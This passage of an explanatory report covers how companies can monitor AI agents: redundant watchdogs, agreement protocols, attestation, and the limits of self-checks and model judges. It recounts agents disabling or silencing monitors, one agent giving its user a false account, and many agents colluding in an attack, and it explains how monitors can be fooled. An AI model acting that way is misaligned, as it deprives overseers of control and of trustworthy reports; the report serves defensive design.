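Adding a third watchdog with the same shared weakness reduces the joint miss rate only from 3.5% to 3.0%, because all three still miss the shared 3%. Making the original two less alike, so that they share only 10% of their failures, reduces the rate to 1.8%. A company with money for one improvement should usually spend it on making its watchdogs less alike.

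Two watchdogs can fail together for many reasons. If both read the same agents' log, both will miss a payment that the log leaves out. If both run under the same administrator account, an intruder with that account can stop both. Two language models may also misread the same sentence. In the Astra case, the main agent and its helper both took a loosely worded instruction as permission to drop the monitor.

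A better pair for the purchasing company would be a short program that matches the bank's payments to approvals and a language model that reads the agents' messages, because they use different evidence and methods. Some bypasses would still be hard for both to detect. For example, if a supplier's forged invoice leads a manager to approve a payment, the records match and the messages look normal. Nobody can know β in advance, but the company can estimate it by testing both watchdogs on the same planted events and counting how often they miss the same ones.

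### Simpler checkers and trusted hardware

One way to end the regress is to make every checker simpler than the thing it checks, until the last one is small enough for a person to read in full. The purchasing company could run a program of a few dozen lines on a small server rented from a different hosting provider. The program should receive a heartbeat every minute, and it phones the on-call auditor if three are missing. It has few ways to fail, and an error in it is likely to be visible.

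The drawback is that simple programs can check only simple things. This one can confirm that the watchdog is running, but not whether it was right to allow yesterday's 1,920-euro payment. Some hard jobs have easy checks. For example, verifying a Merkle tree's inclusion proof takes far less work than writing the log. But a few dozen lines of code can't determine whether a message contains Maria's diagnosis. The small program also depends on an operating system and a phone network whose code nobody at the company has read or will read.

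A simple component can still be useful if the company limits its power. Khan's watchdog, which can refuse held payments but can't approve them, needs less checking because it can do less harm.

The chain of checkers can also end in hardware. A chip can fingerprint the watchdog's code before it runs, much as a trusted execution environment does for a guardrail, and software that runs later can't change the result. This is most useful against an intruder with an administrator account, who could otherwise replace both the watchdog and the program that checks it.

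But the chip establishes only which program started. The fingerprint would not have exposed the Sol case unless it covered the settings that determine who receives alerts. Trust ultimately rests on the chip's manufacturer and the manager who decides which fingerprint is approved, and they may well be more trustworthy than the agents on a server.

### When watchdogs check each other

Watchdogs can also check one another in a circle. Each sends a regular heartbeat signal to the next, which raises an alarm if the signal stops. Every watchdog is checked this way, and the arrangement works well for ordinary crashes because they rarely hit several machines at once. But if something stops all the watchdogs together, such as a faulty update or misuse of a shared administrator account, none is left to raise an alarm.

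Watchdogs can also disagree. If one finds that the log ends in fingerprint 129 and another finds 237, the company knows that something is wrong but not which watchdog to believe. A third watchdog settles it by majority vote if a trustworthy person collects the votes, but three aren't enough if the watchdogs have to settle it among themselves.

Suppose watchdogs A, B and C have to agree on the log's final fingerprint before the agents may resume work. One of them may be faulty and never answer, so each watchdog accepts a fingerprint once it has two matching votes, including its own. An intruder controls C and has shown A and B different versions of the log, so A computes the fingerprint 129 and B computes 237. C sends A a vote for 129 and B a vote for 237. A and B now each have two matching votes, so A accepts 129 and B accepts 237.

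With a fourth watchdog, D, each watchdog can wait for three matching votes before reaching a conclusion. A, B and D cast one vote each, and C can cast two contradictory votes, so there are at most five votes. A, B and D can't reach opposite conclusions, because that would require six.

The same count works for any number. With *n* watchdogs, of which *f* are faulty, each can wait for only n − f votes, because the faulty ones may stay silent. The honest watchdogs cast n − f votes and the faulty ones up to 2f. Opposite conclusions need 2(n − f) votes, so they are impossible if

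(n − f) + 2f < 2(n − f)

which simplifies to n > 3f. The company therefore needs at least 3f + 1 watchdogs: four to tolerate one faulty member, seven to tolerate two. The count shows only that the watchdogs can't reach opposite conclusions. To make sure that they reach one at all, real protocols need several rounds of messages.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when up to f of them may be faulty. The proof assumes that faulty members may do anything, including sending different messages to different members, and that messages are unsigned. It also assumes that messages between honest members arrive and that every member knows who sent each message it receives. Fewer members can suffice if they sign their messages and delivery times have a known limit. If delays are unpredictable, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members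 even with signatures.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that no more than *f* members are faulty. Four watchdogs under one administrator account can all become faulty in the same minute. Four honest watchdogs that read the same rebuilt log will also all agree on 237, even if that figure is wrong.

Most companies don't need such an elaborate setup. One honest watchdog is enough to raise an alarm, so two can tolerate one faulty member, though with some false alarms. Three are enough if a person receives every vote directly. Four are needed when the watchdogs must act together without a person, for example to restart the agents or issue a new anchor. The purchasing company could leave those decisions to its auditors.

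### Separating powers among agents

Dividing powers among the agents reduces how much there is to check. In the Sol case, a helper agent warned against silencing the alerts. The agent in charge ordered the helper to silence them anyway, and it complied. The warning was correct, but it had no effect because the agent in charge could overrule it.

The purchasing company could divide the powers as follows:

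- The payment agent sends payments but can't change the guardrail or the watchdog.
- A coding agent that maintains the software can propose a change to the watchdog but can't install it.
- Someone outside the purchasing team approves such changes.
- The watchdog can hold or refuse a payment but can't approve one.
- Only the internal auditors can restart the agents after a stop.

The operating system and the bank have to enforce this division through accounts and permissions. Instructing an agent to leave the monitor alone isn't enough. The Astra agent had instructions never to disable the monitor, but it weakened that requirement when it passed the job to its helper.

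It is risky to rely on agents alone to keep each other in check. In OpenAI's July test, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Copies of the same model can make the same choice without communicating, because they are likely to interpret an instruction the same way. At least one of the powers above should therefore belong to a person or ordinary software.

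### A person at the end of the chain

Most companies will end the chain of monitors checking monitors with a person, whether they plan to or not. A person can find out things that aren't in any record, for instance by phoning a manager. People also don't share a language model's particular mistakes, and the company can hold them responsible.

People have well-known weaknesses as checkers. Nobody can read tens of millions of runs, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The agent they are checking can also mislead them. The Astra agent's user asked the right question and got a false answer, but could have found the truth by looking at the program. A person who checks a watchdog should therefore examine the system itself and treat an agent's account of it as an unverified claim.

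A manager may also have reasons to hide a payment. Requiring two people from different departments makes this harder but adds another step to the regress. The company then relies on the controls it has always used for its staff, such as audits, contracts and the threat of dismissal.

### Outside auditors and the federal practices

An outside organisation has its own administrators and has less to lose than the company from reporting a fault. It can also compare one company's monitoring with another's. But the company usually pays its auditor and controls what the auditor sees. In METR's investigation, for example, OpenAI selected the first set of transcripts. A yearly audit would also reveal little about a monitor that an agent removes between audits.

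Auditors can deal with part of this by testing the company's own continuous checks. At the purchasing company, auditors could choose the test payment and its timing themselves, get the list of running agents from the hosting provider, and measure how long the person on call takes to respond.

Four days before OpenAI's disclosure, three US agencies published similar advice: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

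It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, including those that ensure human oversight. Both October cases appear to fit if they count as significant. The definition doesn't include the agent's intent, so a company can report such a case before it knows why the agent acted.

Operators should keep agents away from monitors and logs, and have people and AI systems attack the monitors to find weaknesses. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they should also assume that anything a monitor reads may contain an attack on that monitor. During an incident investigation, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. Using a different family would reduce shared failures, though models from different companies still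 make many of the same mistakes.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. Such a policy removes one possible benefit of disabling a monitor, since the agent's own task stops too. The Sol case began when a monitor stalled, and stopping the agents then might have prevented what followed. But the monitor was running normally once the alerts were off, so a policy that covered only outages would not have stopped the agents at that stage. A policy that also covered tampering would have needed another check to detect it.

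Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. For example, the purchasing company could replay the recorded steps of the unapproved payment to the watchdog and see whether it raises an alarm. It should use the recording rather than a fresh run because agents may act differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this variability among the obstacles to investigation that a NIST workshop identified. A successful replay shows that the watchdog would catch the same sequence again, though perhaps not a slightly different one.

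If the incident happened while a model was still in training, the recovery should not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If developers penalise the model whenever the monitor flags it, the model could learn to avoid being flagged while still misbehaving. The monitor would then catch less misbehaviour, even though no one had changed it.

The practices also recommend that independent outside auditors assess an organisation's controls, monitoring and incident detection, and that senior leaders allow work to start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk. These recommendations are voluntary at the federal level, but Illinois will require audits from 2028.

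The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices leave out important evidence and the people who most need help. The practice on monitoring covers the model, the harness, the computer and the network, but it doesn't list identity records, which show which account logged in, what permissions it had and which access tokens it used. Agents act through these accounts, and they can't easily falsify the records because the systems that receive the logins write them.

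The point is a good one, though the author works for a security vendor and may have a commercial interest in it. In the purchasing system, an identity record could show that the buyer had logged in to the bank with the payment agent's token, which a network record would probably miss. Participants in NIST's workshop also asked for better control of the accounts and credentials that agents use. The federal practices address identity in part. Under them, operators should revoke credentials that an agent has accessed, but this covers only credentials under the operator's own control, so an affected third party has to revoke any access tokens in its own systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans further work on autonomous agents, monitoring and logging.

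The complaint about victims is partly right. Under the practices, AI developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised. But the practices contain no advice for those third parties, even though about half of the roughly 30 cases the author counts in the developers' disclosures reached an outside organisation.

Warnings can also come too late. According to the article, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. If the purchasing company's buyer agent misused the chair supplier's website, the supplier might hear of it only after deleting its own login records. Those records may be the only evidence that neither the agent nor the purchasing company could have changed.

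## Why a system cannot fully verify itself

A watchdog can check its own program as well as the agents. At startup it can fingerprint its code, compare the result with a stored value and report that the code is intact. This report is useful when the likely problem is a damaged disk, but much less so when an intruder may have replaced the watchdog, because the replacement can send the same report.

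### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on self-checks has four premises:

1. In a self-check, the component under test produces the report.
2. An intruder who has compromised the component may also control its report.
3. The intruder can then make it report "intact", as a sound component would.
4. A report that would be the same in both cases can't tell them apart.

A report of "intact" therefore can't, by itself, separate a sound system from a compromised one.

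Whether a check is a self-check depends on what counts as the system. If a chip fingerprints the watchdog's code, the watchdog isn't checking itself, but the server that contains both is. The chip can't fully verify itself either, but it is usually much harder to alter than the watchdog.

An intruder does not always control the report. An agent that has edited one log record may not control the program that recomputes the fingerprints. An intruder may also lack something the report requires. In Schneier and Kelsey's logging scheme, for example, the intruder lacks the erased keys, so the logger's evidence about its past remains good.

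Auditors can send the watchdog a random number and ask for a fingerprint of its code combined with that number, so that it can't reuse an old answer. This offers only limited protection, because an intruder who changed the code but kept a copy of the original can compute the right answer from the copy.

The argument also applies only when a component reports that it is intact. A sound component rarely reports that it has been altered, so a failed self-check is good evidence of a problem, and someone should act on it.

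How much a passing report is worth depends on how often a bad component would also pass. Let *p* be the chance, before the check, that something is wrong, and *m* the chance that a bad component still reports "intact". If a sound component always passes, the chance of a problem after an "intact" report is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| What may be wrong | *m* | Chance of a problem after "intact" |
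|---|---|---|
| An accidental fault that the test catches nine times in ten | 10% | 0.1% |
| An intruder who overlooks the self-check half the time | 50% | 0.5% |
| An intruder who always controls the report | 100% | 1% |

Against the last intruder, the auditors know exactly as much after the report as before it.

### What self-checks do catch

Accidents are common enough to make self-checks worth running. Before reading the real log, the watchdog can compute the fingerprints of four fixed records whose correct result is already known, such as 129 in the toy example. A damaged program file or a half-finished update would probably produce a different number. The test takes almost no time, and if the result is wrong, the watchdog can stop before it raises many false alarms.

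Compilers have a well-known test of this kind. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language that they translate, so they can compile themselves. Their developers use this for a test that Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes. If c(s, b) is the result of compiling source code *s* with compiler *b*, and *m* is some existing compiler, the developers compute

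m_0 = c(s, m), m_1 = c(s, m_0), m_2 = c(s, m_1)

The executable m_0 may differ from the others because a different compiler produced it. But m_0 and m_1 come from the same source code, so they should produce identical output. If m_1 and m_2 differ, something is wrong.

The test is popular because it finds many unintentional errors. It exercises only the language features that the compiler itself uses, so it can miss faults in other features. More seriously, a maliciously corrupted compiler can pass the test and produce another corrupted compiler.

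### Trusting trust

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), shows that a compiler can put a hidden flaw into the programs it produces, including later versions of itself, even when the flaw no longer appears in any source code. Reading the source, however carefully, can't rule this out. Thompson noted that other programs that handle programs could be used in the same way, and that flaws get harder to detect closer to the hardware.

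The purchasing company's auditors could therefore approve every line of the watchdog's source code while the server runs a program that does something else. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. This is reasonable advice for a small team, but few companies know who wrote their compilers.

Wheeler's reply is to bring in a second compiler of independent origin. Diverse double-compiling takes three steps:

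1. Compile the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, the version that supposedly built it, with a trusted compiler.
2. Use the result to compile the suspect compiler's own source code.
3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect executable.

In the first step, the trusted compiler's output should behave like the parent compiler, but its bytes can differ and usually do. In the second step, this output compiles in the parent's place, so it should produce exactly what the real parent would have produced. The method therefore replaces a very hard question, whether two different executables behave the same way, with an easy one, whether two files are identical.

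If they match, and certain other assumptions hold, the suspect executable corresponds to its source code. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and a small Lisp compiler that was deliberately corrupted. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt the original compiler and every later application of the test. This becomes harder each time another organisation repeats the test with a different trusted compiler.

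The trusted compiler can be slow and basic because it only has to do this one job, but someone still has to trust it. A match also doesn't show that the source code is harmless. Wheeler warns of source code that looks benign but was written to create a vulnerability, so someone still has to read the source, which double-compiling makes worthwhile.

Wheeler's method is a good answer to Thompson's attack, but it relies on a second compiler that the attacker hasn't reached, so it doesn't let a compiler verify itself. The purchasing company can apply the same idea to its watchdog by having two departments build it from the same source on separate machines and compare fingerprints. If both departments use the same corrupted compiler, the fingerprints will still match.

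### Remote attestation

Comparing executables shows what someone built, but the server may be running something else. Remote attestation, which Jin and colleagues used for a guardrail, lets an outsider check which software a machine has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out its general structure for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that publishes internet standards. If the auditors want to check the watchdog's server, it could work like this:

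1. The people who reviewed the watchdog give the auditors the fingerprints of the approved software, known as reference values.
2. When the server starts, a protected part of it measures the software by computing its fingerprints.
3. The auditors' machine sends a random number.
4. The protected part signs the fingerprints and the random number with a key that the watchdog's own software can't read.
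5. The auditors' machine verifies the signature, checks the random number and compares the fingerprints with the reference values.
6. If anything differs, the company stops relying on the watchdog and holds large payments until someone has investigated.

The component that measures software has to be isolated from that software, or the software could forge the evidence. Many machines measure software in layers, and normally no layer supplies the claims about itself. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it.

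The lowest layer, the root of trust, has no layer beneath it to measure it, so the manufacturer vouches for it. The manufacturer also has to protect the signing key when putting it into the device, perhaps with another key, which needs protection too. Manufacturers end this chain with a mixture of cryptography and physical security, and some rely on locked doors and limited access.

If the key is secret and the measuring part works, attestation proves which software the server loaded, but not that the software behaves well. A watchdog with a bug that makes it ignore payments on Sundays still has the correct fingerprint if the reviewers approved that version.

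Attestation also describes a machine's state at only one moment. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the state can change immediately after the machine produces the evidence. The random number shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement may date from when the server started, perhaps weeks earlier.

One use of attestation is a stricter version of the watchdog timer, which runs in protected hardware and forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the system's health. It is meant to stop malicious software from keeping control of a device by blocking the restarts needed to install updates. A restart wouldn't fix the Sunday bug, because the server would load the same approved program again.

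### Rice's theorem

Attestation leaves open whether the approved software behaves well, and no program can determine this for all software. By Rice's theorem, published in 1953, no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

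The reason is easiest to see from an example. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether it ever approves a payment. Take any program *M* and any input *w*, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs *M* on *w* in isolation.
2. If *M* finishes, it approves a payment of 1,920 euros.

The new program approves a payment exactly when *M* finishes on *w*. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the checker can't exist.

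The theorem is about a single method that works for every program, but a company only needs to verify its own watchdog, which it can write so that people can prove things about it. Such proofs exist even for complicated programs. Wheeler describes CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, whose developers proved that the code it generates does what the source specifies.

A checker can also be useful without deciding every case. It can accept only programs it can show to be safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, give the example of a rule that a program must eventually finish. No checker can decide this for all programs, but one can run each program for 100 steps on every relevant input and accept only those that finish in that time, even though this rejects a program that would finish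 in 101 steps.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could check them all. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that, if the range of inputs is unlimited, nobody can decide any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI that can carry out any computation. One such property is that the system always stays within its instructions. The argument has some force for agents that write and run their own code, because one fixed agent can then behave like almost any program, depending on its input. But it rules out only a procedure that is always right. Developers could still prove that a particular agent has no account at the bank and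 that all its requests pass through the guardrail, without predicting what it will request.

### What a monitor can enforce

A watchdog that can stop an unapproved payment just before it happens avoids much of the difficulty, because it doesn't have to predict whether the payment agent will ever attempt one. Hamlen and colleagues note that monitors can enforce some rules this way even though no analysis of the program beforehand could decide whether it obeys them.

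Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of this approach. The result applies to monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a violation, with no information about its future steps or about what it would have done in other runs. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, meaning that it forbids some identifiable bad event. Formally, if *G* is the set of permitted runs, then for every run σ

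σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

Here σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the run and τ is any continuation. In words, every forbidden run reaches a point after which no continuation can make it acceptable.

| Rule in the purchasing system | Safety property? | Can the monitor enforce it by stopping the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above 1,000 euros goes out without approval | Yes | Yes, if every payment passes through the monitor |
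| Every supplier eventually gets paid | No, because an unpaid supplier could still be paid later | No |
| Every supplier gets paid within 30 days | Yes, because day 31 settles it | No, because stopping the agents doesn't stop the calendar |
| Orders reveal nothing about employees' health | No, because one run isn't enough to tell | No, though it can enforce a stricter rule |

The 30-day rule shows that a safety property isn't always enforceable. Hamlen and colleagues later confirmed that Schneider's class is an upper bound on what monitors can enforce, even with the added requirement that the monitor can compute its decision. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A watchdog that can't prevent a late payment can still issue a warning on day 25 or raise an alarm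 on day 31.

The rule about health is harder to check. Suppose the planner orders an orthopaedic chair for Maria without mentioning her slipped disc. Whether the order reveals anything depends on what the planner would have ordered for a healthy employee. If everyone gets an orthopaedic chair, the supplier learns nothing. The monitor sees only the order the planner sent, so it can't make the comparison.

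The monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no emails to outsiders after an agent has read a health file. Schneider gives a similar example, in which a program may not send messages after reading a file. The stricter rule protects Maria's diagnosis but also blocks harmless emails.

Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring it cannot. Hamlen and colleagues consider a secret file whose existence must not affect what an untrusted program does. No monitor can enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But someone can rewrite the program so that its directory listings always omit the file. The company could similarly give the planner a list of approved chairs for each employee and withhold the medical assessments, so that nobody has to work out whether a diagnosis influenced an order.

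Schneider's monitor, like Anderson's reference monitor, has to see every relevant step and be safe from tampering. If an agent can get around the monitor or change it, the theorem no longer applies.

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which people often cite to explain why a system can't verify itself, is about a narrower problem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2013), no consistent formal system in which one can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

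Re-verifying a log doesn't require a proof of this kind, because it is a finite calculation that always ends with an answer. Checking a proof is equally mechanical, even in the systems to which Gödel's theorem applies. The encyclopedia's entry, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, notes that one can always decide whether a given sequence of formulas is a valid proof. It is harder to determine whether a proof exists at all.

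Gödel's theorem would matter if the company wanted a proof-checking system to prove that its own axioms never lead to a contradiction. A stronger system may be able to prove this, as standard set theory does for ordinary arithmetic, but then the company would have to trust the stronger system.

Self-checks have a parallel in elementary logic. An inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. So even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be no reassurance. A watchdog's report that it is intact is no reassurance either, because a compromised watchdog can send the same report.

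Gödel's first theorem says that any consistent, effectively axiomatized formal system that includes basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. From this, the recent paper *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes that some alignment properties will be true but unprovable in any framework adequate for describing an AGI. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the particular property someone wants to verify is unprovable.

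*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) proves that for any checker there is some truth that it can't verify, and gives a version of the result for systems that can read only a limited amount of text. That truth may differ from one checker to another, so the result doesn't show that there is a single truth no checker can verify. According to the paper, its results also don't stop AI systems from proving things that humans have not yet proved.

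For a company, the theorem is therefore mainly a reason to have a second checker that works differently from the first. Neither this theorem nor Gödel's justifies leaving a log unchecked.

### Language models that judge their own work

A language model can be a poor judge of its own work even if nobody has tampered with it. If it misread an invoice when making a payment, it may misread the invoice again when reviewing the payment. It may also rate its own writing more highly than equally good writing by another model, a bias known as self-preference.

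Using a different model to check the agent solves only part of the problem, because models often make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 invoices into four categories and gets 100 wrong. A second model sorts them too, and the watchdog raises an alarm wherever the two disagree. Suppose the second model also gets 40 of those 100 invoices wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the agent on 60% of those 40, the rate in Kim and colleagues' tests, 24 errors cause no alarm. If it picked at random among the three wrong categories, only about 13 would go undetected.

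Self-preference is harder to measure than it looks, because a model that rates its own work highly may simply be right. A company can test for it by collecting work from two models in which it already knows the errors, and having each model judge both sets. These made-up results show how many of 100 known errors each judge misses:

| Judge | Errors in model A's work missed | Errors in model B's work missed |
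|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 18 |
| Model B | 20 | 16 |

Model A misses 12 more errors in its own work than in B's, but this overstates its bias, because B also finds A's errors harder to spot. To allow for this, the company can add the two results where a model judges itself, subtract the other two, and halve the difference:

((30 + 16) − (18 + 20)) / 2 = 4

On average, a model misses about four more errors per hundred when checking its own work, assuming the bias is equally strong in both models.

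When B judges A's work instead of A judging its own, misses fall from 30 to 20. Only four of the ten fewer misses come from removing self-preference. The other six come from B being the better judge. A company that assumed the whole improvement came from independence might replace B with a weaker model from a third supplier and end up with more misses.

A hundred errors from each model are also too few for a firm conclusion. The measured bias is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight, so the true bias could be zero. To reduce the margin to two points, the company would need about 1,600 known errors from each model, which is more than most companies could collect.

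The company can avoid much of this by using model judges only for questions that can't be answered from an outside record, such as whether a message hints at Maria's diagnosis. As in Anthropic's auto mode, the judge should not see the agent's account of its work.
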